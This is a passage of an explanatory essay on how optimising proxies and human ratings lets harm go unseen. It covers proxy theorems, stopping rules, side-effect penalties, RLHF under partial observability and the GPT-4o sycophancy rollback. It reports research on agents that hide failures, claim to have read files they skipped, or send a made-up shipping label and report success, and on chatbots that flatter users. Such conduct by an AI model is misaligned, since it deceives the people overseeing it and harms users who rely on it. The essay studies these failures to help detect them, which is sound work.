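Optimising the proxy drives every attribute it omits to its lower bound. The system is therefore guaranteed to miss the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and to end up worse than it began if Actual Balance holds. Both conditions use the actual lower bounds and allow utility to be bounded below.

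The platform satisfies Minimal Balance, because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). It does not satisfy Actual Balance when it starts from (1, 1, 7, 7), because the state (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0), which has no well-being, has a true utility of 17.32, higher than the starting 16. The same is true of a state with no diversity. Optimising the proxy still lowers the platform's true utility to 14.14, so Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. Actual Balance compares the start with states in which only one unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound, whereas optimising this proxy pushes both to their lower bounds. A weaker condition would cover the platform by requiring only that the start be better than every state in which all the unmentioned attributes are at their lower bounds. The best of those states has a true utility of 14.14, which is below the starting 16.

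An advantage of Actual Balance is that people can sometimes judge whether it holds without measuring anything precisely. Neth's example is a university department that counts publications. Its members may be unable to measure how significant their research is, but still be confident that no number of insignificant papers would be better than what they do now.

### How common are such losses?

All these theorems describe where optimisation ends, and Neth points out that they don't show how soon the trouble starts. Simulations give some idea of how often it starts at all. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised proxies in thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. (Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Each proxy was a blend of the true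 reward and an unrelated random one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose to a peak and then fell. That percentage depends on how the researchers generated their proxies, so it does not carry over to real systems, but it shows that a fall is neither rare nor inevitable.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any limit on a proxy's error, however small, some proxy within that limit is catastrophic to optimise. But the proof constructs such a proxy on purpose, and the paper describes it as "not particularly natural".

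In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) conclude that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. They call an outcome catastrophic if its true reward is well below what aimless behaviour would achieve. Avoiding catastrophe would require an objective containing an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The result does not depend on outcomes getting arbitrarily bad, because they restrict true reward to between −1 and 1. An agent that acts at random is safe under the same conditions, because doing that much damage takes skill.

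### Changing the proxy over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model to let a person watch the state and replace the proxy at regular intervals. This does not help in the worst case, where the system might destroy an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only safe choice then is to switch the system off immediately. They therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers unmentioned attributes only as much as it must to raise the proxy. Under this assumption, a proxy made up of the most sensitive attributes raises true utility, provided that the system moves slowly enough for the person to replace the proxy in time.

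On the platform at (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and quality are the scarcest attributes, so utility is most sensitive to them and the designers' proxy is the right one. At (5, 5, 5, 5), utility is equally sensitive to all four attributes, and optimization of the proxy should stop. Recognizing that point requires knowing how much diversity and well-being are left, which can't be determined from revenue and quality alone.

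A second method always reaches the best state. It puts only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, holds the others fixed, then repeats. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the designers could start with revenue and diversity. Their squares add up to 50, so the best split is 5 each, which gives (5, 1, 5, 7) and a true utility of 18. Doing the same with quality and well-being then gives (5, 5, 5, 5) and a true utility of 20.

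The second step needs a proxy that includes well-being, which the designers left out because it was so hard to measure. Neth objects more generally that this remedy requires people to measure everything, when they use proxies because they can't. A NeurIPS reviewer added that sensitivities depend on true utility, and designers who knew true utility could simply optimise it. The objection is weaker against the first method, which needs only a correct judgement of which attributes matter most at the moment. Using several proxies at once can also help, but Neth observes that the whole set can still miss an attribute that nobody can measure.

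### Stopping in time

Neth also considers a less demanding remedy, "chill optimization". The designers optimise the best proxy they have, stop when true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much.

On the platform, the designers would stop at or just after (5, 5, 5, 5). But the effects on true utility may take time to appear. If a decline first shows only after the proxy has risen by another four points, the platform is already at (7, 7, 1, 1) and has lost its entire gain. Neth adds that true utility can fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, so the designers also need to work out what caused a decline. They can't use the proxy to detect a decline or find its cause, because the proxy rises throughout.

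Karwowski and colleagues devised a stopping rule that does not require anyone to track true utility while the system runs. They treat the proxy and the true reward as directions in space, and measure the proxy's error by the angle between them. At an angle of zero, both rank all possible behaviours in the same order. As long as the angle is below 90°, moving in the proxy's direction raises the true reward as well, until the system reaches the edge of what is possible. From then on it can only slide along the edge, and the slide may carry it away from the true reward. The designers choose θ, the largest angle they think possible, and stop as soon as

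proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's vector

Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within θ of the proxy would be falling.

The same geometry applies to the platform. True utility gives the four attributes weights of (1, 1, 1, 1), and the proxy gives them weights of (1, 1, 0, 0). The angle between these two vectors is 45°, and the proxy's vector has a length of √2, so the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.4 per unit of distance at the start, 1 at (5, 5, 5, 5), and only 0.2 at (7, 7, 1, 1). With the correct angle, the rule therefore stops the platform at its best state. Other angles stop it elsewhere:

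| Assumed angle θ | State where the platform stops | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 3.5, 3.5, 6.1, 6.1 | 19.3 |
| 45° (correct) | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| 30° | 6.1, 6.1, 3.5, 3.5 | 19.3 |
| 5° | 7.04, 7.04, 0.62, 0.62 | 15.3 |

Moderate errors do little damage in this example. Designers who remembered diversity but forgot well-being would calculate an angle of 35° and stop at 19.7, above the starting value of 16. But designers who thought their proxy was nearly perfect would end up below 16.

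In Karwowski and colleagues' own experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any one of the possible true rewards would begin to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. If the real angle is larger than θ, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but reliable measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. The rule therefore still requires measuring the true reward, but at an earlier stage.

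Marklund and colleagues' theory also supports limiting an agent's capability. Under the same conditions that make unlimited capability catastrophic, limiting it by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. But the proxy score is a poor guide to the right amount, because a more capable agent scores higher on the proxy even when it does more harm.

### Holding everything else steady

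If the attributes that the proxy leaves out cannot change, then every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a one-line proof of this, but very little gain may be possible. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the platform is already using all of its resource. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, revenue and quality cannot grow, and true utility stays at 16 when it could be 20.

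Keeping things constant can also do harm in a world that changes by itself. A NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of a robot in a garden where a tree is growing and the proxy leaves out the tree's height. To hold the height constant, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree.

There may also be too many costs to list, as with the robot and the vase in the first section. Researchers have therefore looked for impact measures, which penalise a system for disrupting its surroundings in general. One of the best known is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*. AUP is based on the observation that the same damage gets in the way of many different goals. Spilled paint, for example, is a problem for anyone who wants a clean floor, whatever they want it for. A robot that can still pursue various random goals has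 therefore probably avoided the damage people would mind, even if none of those goals is what people want.

AUP changes the reward for taking action a in state s to

R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the ordinary reward, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ is how well the agent could still do at random goal i after taking a given action, N is the number of random goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

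Suppose a robot earns 1 for a shortcut that breaks a vase and 0.9 for a detour that disturbs nothing. Two of its four random goals involve the vase, and breaking it cuts the robot's prospects on each from 5 to 0. The average change is (5 + 5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2.5, and the robot's penalty is λ times that average. With λ = 0.1, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the robot takes the detour. With λ = 0.02, the shortcut is worth 0.95, so the robot breaks the vase.

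Comparing each action with doing nothing solves the problem of the tree, which grows whether or not the robot acts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows why the choice of comparison matters. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Agents penalised for departures from the starting state tended to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have counted as a departure. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. When the penalty compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both behaviours.

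### How well attainable utility preservation works

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP on five small grid puzzles, each with one possible side effect. The full version needed only five random goals to achieve the best outcome on all five puzzles, while an ordinary learning agent did so on two.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses a much harder test, the game SafeLife. Its world is a large grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, so one move can set off a chain of changes. The agent earned reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours. Green patterns, the unmentioned attribute, did not affect the reward, but the researchers recorded how much the agent disturbed them. The table compares AUP, using a single random goal, with the same learning method without a penalty.

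| Task | Damage to green patterns, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, with more green patterns around | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

AUP reduced the damage on every task, without any information about green cells. But some damage always remained, and on the last task most of it remained. A cruder penalty for any change to the starting grid protected the green patterns better on the three tasks without random cells. Where cells appeared at random, the agent with that penalty usually earned no reward.

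The researchers could tell whether the penalty worked only because they knew to measure damage to green cells. The agent did not need that measure. The researchers also needed something similar to choose the penalty's strength, λ. When λ was too high, the agent stopped moving altogether.

Another limit of AUP is that it needs a harmless way of doing nothing, which some situations do not offer. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. A penalty based on comparison with the crash would ignore coffee spilled in the car, because the spill makes no difference by comparison. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli note that an agent can still make serious mistakes while it is learning, that its random goals may not register distant effects, and that nobody had yet tested the method on agents that see only part of their surroundings.

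Effects far from the agent are the most important source of missed harm. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an action only if it changes how well the agent can achieve its auxiliary goals. A chatbot that gives a user bad advice about a medicine can still do everything it could do before, so it receives no penalty unless one of those goals depends on the user's health and the chatbot has some way to observe it.

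*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents. It replaces the random goals with scores from a panel of overseers and adjusts the strength of the penalty after every action. The penalty increases when someone observes a harmful outcome and decreases when nobody does, so a missed harm would make the system less cautious.

Software agents are an easier case because a computer can keep a complete record of what they change. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for "harmful success", in which an agent completes an ordinary task but also causes harm, such as by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. The office tests in *Task Success Is Not Enough* compare everything an agent changed with what the user had authorised. Unauthorised changes were more common in tasks where records depended on one another or where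 the agent had to work across several tools. This approach requires a full record of the agent's effects and a decision about which of them the user would accept, but it doesn't require random goals or an estimate of an angle. The record is no longer complete once the effects reach people outside the computer.

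## What happens when people rate AI work they see only in part?

People who rate AI work may leave something out of their ratings because they never saw it, whereas the platform designers in the last section left well-being out of their proxy because they couldn't measure it. Someone who asks an agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) to install a program will usually read its final message and perhaps a log, but not every command and error. Researchers call this partial observability. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what a model learns from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) under these conditions.

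### What training infers from a partial view

Write

- s for everything that happens during a task,
- G(s) for the true return, which is how good that course of events really is,
- O(s) for what the evaluator sees of it,
- B(s′ | o) for the probability that the evaluator gives to s′ after seeing o.

The evaluator cannot rate G(s) directly. The best available estimate is an average over everything that might have happened, given what is visible:

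G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

In the model, the evaluator compares two runs of a task and picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). Here d is the estimate for the first run minus the estimate for the second, and β measures how consistently the evaluator chooses. Bigger differences lead to more consistent choices, so enough comparisons reveal the size of a difference as well as its direction.

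Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. It therefore infers G_obs when it should infer G, and trains the model to maximize G_obs. Two runs that look the same to the evaluator get the same score, however different they are.

### A worked example

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 and a failed one −4. If the log shows an error, the evaluator knows that the installation failed. If it shows no error, the evaluator assumes a 70% chance of success and scores the work

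0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4) = 3

Raters score a failure with no visible error 7 points too high and a real success 3 points too low. Training therefore rewards the agent for hiding its failures, and for proving its successes as long as doing so reduces its reward by less than 3 points.

The table compares three ways of working. An agent that hides its errors misses the chance to fix them, so we assume its success rate falls from 80% to 50%. Proof of success carries a penalty of 2 because the user has to read a long log.

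| How the agent works | Success rate | True return | Evaluator's score | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets errors show, adds no proof | 80% | 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Hides errors | 50% | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Lets errors show, proves each success | 80% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that reports plainly has the highest true return but the lowest score. Training selects the agent that hides its errors, which has the lowest true return. If hiding were impossible, training would select the agent that proves its successes, and the user would lose 1.6 per task compared with plain reporting.

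A more sceptical evaluator doesn't solve the problem, because plain reporting never scores best while hiding errors is possible. A hidden failure always scores at least as well as a visible one. Hiding errors scores best when the evaluator's trust in an error-free log is above 64%, and proving every success scores best when that trust is lower.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each run:

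- overestimation error E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation error E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

They then average these errors over everything an agent does and compare the agent with a reference, usually the best possible agent. An agent shows **deceptive inflation** if its average overestimation error and its average score are both higher than the reference's. It shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower than the reference's. The evaluator is then better informed but worse off. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

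Their main theorem concerns the case where training selects an agent that is not truly the best, and the best agent does not get the top score. The selected agent must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every agent:

average E⁺ − average E⁻ = average score − true return

The selected agent has a higher score and a lower true return than the best agent, so its score minus its true return is larger. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the selected agent must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. In the example, hiding errors raises the difference from −2.4 to +2. It meets both definitions, since overestimation rises from 0 to 3.5 and underestimation falls from 2.4 to 1.5. Underestimation falls because there are fewer successes to underrate.

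The theorem assumes that a given course of events always looks the same to the evaluator, that the evaluator chooses according to the formula above, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the agent with the highest score. Lang and colleagues accept that real people do not follow this formula, but expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. The theorem does not give the size of the loss, which could be small.

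Lang and colleagues also give an example in which no way of choosing between the runs would help. Two outcomes look identical to the evaluator. One action usually leads to the better of the two but sometimes leads to a third outcome that looks different, while another action always leads to the worse one. If the evaluator prefers the way the first two outcomes look, training selects the action that always leads to the worse one. If the evaluator prefers the third outcome, training selects for that instead.

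### Simulated installations

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on two small simulated tasks, with a computed evaluator in place of a person. In task A, the agent installs a driver and can then try to install a second package. Success adds 10 to the agent's reward, failure subtracts 5, and hiding a failure subtracts 1 more. If the second package doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have hidden a failure or never tried. In task B, the optional package adds 5 if it installs and subtracts 1 if it fails. A successful installation doesn't appear in the log unless the agent produces a detailed one, which subtracts 1. If the package doesn't appear, the agent either installed it without a detailed log or never tried.

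The researchers trained one agent with standard RLHF and another with a version that accounted for the evaluator's limited view. The losses below follow from the values of the outcomes.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief when the log is silent | Standard RLHF | Average loss | RLHF that models the evaluator's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Tries and hides failures | 0.5 | Makes the same mistake |
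| A, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly | 3.5 | Correctly does not try |
| B, 50% | 90% quiet success | Does not try | 2 | Correctly installs without a detailed log |
| B, 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with a detailed log | 0.5 | Correctly installs without a detailed log |

The largest loss occurs when the evaluator is suspicious. With a 10% chance of success, the agent should not try to install the second package. But if the log showed nothing about that package, the evaluator would suspect a hidden failure, so the agent visibly attempts an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues prove that whenever the chance of success in task A is above zero but below one third, standard RLHF cannot find the right behaviour, however suspicious the evaluator is.

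The experiments also varied the evaluator's beliefs and the penalties for hiding errors and for detailed logs. The trained agent's behaviour matched the theory in every setting of task A and all but four settings of task B. These results confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about how real evaluators form beliefs.

### Recovering the true return

In the worked example, the evaluator's choices reveal a gap of 7 between a log with no error and a log with one. Standard RLHF uses this as the gap between success and failure. If the designers know that the evaluator believes an error-free log means a 70% chance of success, they can calculate the true gap as 7/0.7 = 10.

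This calculation assumes that a hidden failure is exactly as bad as a visible one. Without that assumption, the score of 3 for an error-free log fits many combinations of values:

| Value of success | Value of a hidden failure | Score of an error-free log |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −4 | 4.2 − 1.2 = 3 |
| 9 | −11 | 6.3 − 3.3 = 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 + 0.9 = 3 |

If these are the only relevant ratings, collecting more of them will not distinguish the three rows. Training an agent on the last row would not reward success more than a hidden failure.

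Lang and colleagues describe exactly what remains unknown. Suppose someone changes the true returns in a way that averages to zero, under the evaluator's beliefs, for everything the evaluator might see. The evaluator's choices then stay the same. The change must also be possible to produce by assigning a reward to each state along the way, since a return is a sum of such rewards. The set of changes that meet both requirements is the ambiguity, written

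ker B ∩ im Γ

where B is the table of the evaluator's beliefs and Γ turns rewards for states into returns for whole runs. If the only member of this set is "no change", the choices determine the true return up to a constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

Task B has no ambiguity. A silent log leaves the evaluator unsure only between a quiet success and no attempt. Comparisons of other runs are enough to work out the value of no attempt, and the score of a silent log then gives the value of a quiet success.

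Task A is ambiguous because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set up to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks the two equally likely, a value of 10 for both versions fits the evaluator's choices as well as 0 without hiding and 20 with it. A learner that settles on the second pair will hide errors even though it models the evaluator correctly. This explains the failure in the first row of the experiments. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck. In another of their examples, some returns that fit the choices lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

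When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. For example, designers who assumed 65% trust instead of 70% would calculate a gap of 10.8 instead of 10. Finding out what evaluators believe is the harder problem, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody has a belief about every possible state of a complex computer system.

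*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler description, in which the evaluator judges how strongly a run shows each of a set of features. It proves that designers can replace the evaluator's exact belief model with any model that can represent every combination of returns and feedback the true one allows. This work is also theoretical.

### Can evaluators learn how an agent behaves?

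One objection to this theory is that it assumes the evaluator's beliefs don't change. A person who works with the same agent for months should notice if they keep finding failures in work whose logs showed no errors.

Lang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the agent behaves and how its surroundings respond, and reasons perfectly about both, because the average score then equals the true return. In the worked example, the evaluator would know that half of the error-hiding agent's clean logs conceal a failure, and would score each at 1. The plain agent's clean logs always mean success, so they would score 6. The averages would match the true returns of 1 and 4, and training would select plain reporting. Individual scores could still be wrong, but the errors would cancel out in the average, which the evaluator could get right without looking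 at the logs.

Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The agent changes throughout training, and the evaluator would have to know which version produced each log.

An evaluator who learns more slowly gets only part of the benefit. Suppose the agent in the example hides its errors until the evaluator finds out that half of the clean logs conceal failures, and lowers their trust in clean logs from 70% to 50%. Hiding errors now scores 1, plain reporting scores 0 and proving each success scores 2.4. Training then switches the agent to proving its successes, which raises the true return from 1 to 2.4, but plain reporting would bring 4. The 50% becomes a self-confirming belief, because every log now shows either an error or a proof of success. The evaluator sees no more clean logs, and so never learns that those of a plainly reporting agent would deserve full trust.

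Evaluators can also become less careful with experience. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who supervise agents gradually become passive monitors, and that a tired overseer may approve a plan quickly because its explanation is fluent. Training on those approvals can then reinforce the agent behaviour that weakened the overseer's judgement.

### Evidence from training

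In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop where the assistant had information about the products but the customer could see only their prices. In some cases the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, in others it knew that the product lacked the feature, and in the rest it didn't know either way. The table shows how often a small model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

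| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so the assistant's information supported 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterwards, while the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to over 80%. Lang and colleagues call this pattern deceptive inflation. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's internal beliefs, and concluded that its claims had become less tied to those beliefs, not that it had become confused about the products. After training, statements that were literally true but misleading damaged customers' choices nearly twice as much as before.

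*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a better-known experiment, but it is weaker evidence. The paper reported that training made models better at persuading people that wrong answers were right. In a comparison run that rewarded only correct answers, people's approval of wrong answers rose much less. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code for the question-answering task and found that the reward model, which stood in for a human judge, never saw the story that the questions were about. The model being trained saw only part of the story, and 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from that part.

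When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the original effect disappeared. With the new model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. A judge who couldn't see the story therefore prevented the model from learning to answer correctly, but didn't reliably make it less accurate. Their critique covered only one of the original settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

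### Evidence from agents' reports

Lang and colleagues leave out the fact that many agents write the reports people use to judge them. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) define deception by such agents as a report that makes the work look more successful than it was. An evaluator who believes such a report makes an overestimation error. Guo, Liu and colleagues gave eleven models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. When the agents could not open the file they needed, they failed to report this in 27.5% of runs for GPT-4.1, the lowest rate, and 97.5% for Kimi-K2, the highest. Changing the instructions reduced the behaviour only a little.

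In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve newer models to review sets of files. Nothing in the tasks was broken, and the files fitted within each model's memory. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. The agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it had missed files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

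These results show how much trust a report deserves when it admits no gap, which is the same quantity as the 70% in the worked example:

| Model | Reports that admitted no gap | Share of these where the agent had read every file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 92 | 20% |
| All twelve models | 988 | 37% |

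The range across models weakens the idea that evaluators will learn how much to trust AI reports. Someone who had learned the right level of trust for Claude Fable 5 would trust GPT-5.6-terra's reports far too much, and would need to learn again after each change of model.

The type of task also matters, so a good result on one kind of task is weak evidence about another. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks such as shopping and email, while putting pressure on them through tool failures, usage limits and conflicting instructions. An automated auditor compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. The auditor found no deception in any Claude Opus 5 run that received a clear verdict, and found the most in Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs. Yet in Smyth and colleagues' test, Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36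 of its 61 incomplete runs.

Neither test shows that training on partial views caused the behaviour. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that current models have a general tendency to seek apparent success, but describes this as speculative. Zhang and colleagues do show how a score can favour a misleading report. In two runs of one task, the agent had to forward a shipping label, but the file was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. The other sent a made-up substitute and reported success, and it got the higher score for completing the task.

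Automated evaluators can make the same mistake as people. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that a language model acting as judge may give an agent credit for what it says it did, pass a failed run, and so select worse agents during training. It proposes revising the judge's written instructions using a small set of runs whose true outcomes are known. Lang and colleagues similarly suggest that human evaluations combine many cheap ratings based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on a full view.

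## What harms did user ratings of chatbots miss?

A chatbot's users usually read everything it writes, unlike people supervising an agent. Their ratings can still miss harm, because they may not know whether its advice is good or what will happen if they follow it. The best-documented cases involve sycophancy, flattering people or agreeing with them even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Researchers later looked for similar behaviour in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

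### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained ChatGPT. Training already combined several reward signals, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also added more recent data and changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations.

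Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but such changes can do harm together. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 2 points higher than a flattering one, while a thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 1.5 points higher and another change scores it 1 point higher. With only one of these additions, the candid reply still scores higher overall, by 0.5 or 1 point. With both, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.5.

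OpenAI believes that something like this happened, but it is more certain of some parts than of others:

| Part of the update | What OpenAI established | What OpenAI called likely or possible |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | The update added them as a reward | They probably amplified the shift towards agreeable replies |
| Main reward | Training used it alongside other rewards | The changes together weakened its influence, which had kept sycophancy in check |
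| Memory | It makes sycophancy worse in some cases | It may have contributed, but OpenAI has no evidence of a broad effect |

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither statement describes a comparison run without the thumbs reward, which would test its effect directly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a firmer account in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on conversations that users had liked.

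Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict thumbs ratings, and that GPT-4o then learned to exploit that model. He also quotes researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. An outside rater would have less reason to favor a reply that flatters the user.

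### Why the launch checks did not stop it

Before a launch, OpenAI scored the model on fixed sets of test questions, asked experts to try it, ran safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users, and gave it to a small share of real users in an A/B test. The model generally did well on the test questions, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

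The A/B test counted thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. But training had already rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence of anything except that training had worked. The test could not show whether the model now pleased people in ways that were bad for them.

Usage data was no better as a safeguard. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred this version, known inside OpenAI as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Bing researchers in the first section recommended counting return visits because satisfied users come back. Return visits are a useful measure for a search engine, where bad results drive people away, but flattery can bring people back to a chatbot even when it harms them.

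The only warnings came from some expert testers, who told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, and from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found it too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and its measurements, and it launched the model because the users who had tried it responded well, a decision it later called wrong. Lambert is more sympathetic, arguing that researchers are trained to trust what they can measure and that a large set of good scores can easily look complete.

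Complaints began as soon as the update reached all users. OpenAI watched the reaction for two days, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

The complaints led OpenAI to withdraw HH, which had changed ChatGPT abruptly, but they did much less about the milder sycophancy that users had already experienced for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that more than one update had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones.

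Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot account for all these cases, and this kind of reporting cannot show how many would have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI was poorly placed to find out because it searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

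### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give expert testers more weight, and let some users volunteer for an earlier round of testing. It also promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results looked good. In its first statement, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in the feedback it collects.

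OpenAI has since begun testing for sycophancy. It reported that the main GPT-5 model, released in August 2025, scored nearly three times better than the latest GPT-4o on a fixed set of test messages. It also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, where the rate fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. HH got through because this second measurement was missing. An A/B test can now count sycophantic replies as well as satisfied users.

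In October 2025, OpenAI added test sets for sensitive conversations after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. Language models grade the replies. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores can measure improvement on hard cases but not how often the models respond badly in ordinary use. The launch tests for GPT-5.4 also include OpenAI's set of difficult conversations modelled on real ones.

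Test scores alone do not show whether OpenAI would hold back a popular model that scored badly. The company has remained under pressure to release such a model. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees in a message that the safer model was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

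### Looking for harm in Claude conversations

OpenAI's account explains how ratings can favour a sycophantic model, but it gives no count of the conversations that went wrong. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, attempted such a count for Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave people "disempowered", which they define in terms of beliefs, values and actions. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

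- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot leads the person to think that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the person cares about the forest, but takes on the chatbot's view that economic needs come first.
- **Action distortion:** the person asks the chatbot to write a public comment, and the comment doesn't express what they think.

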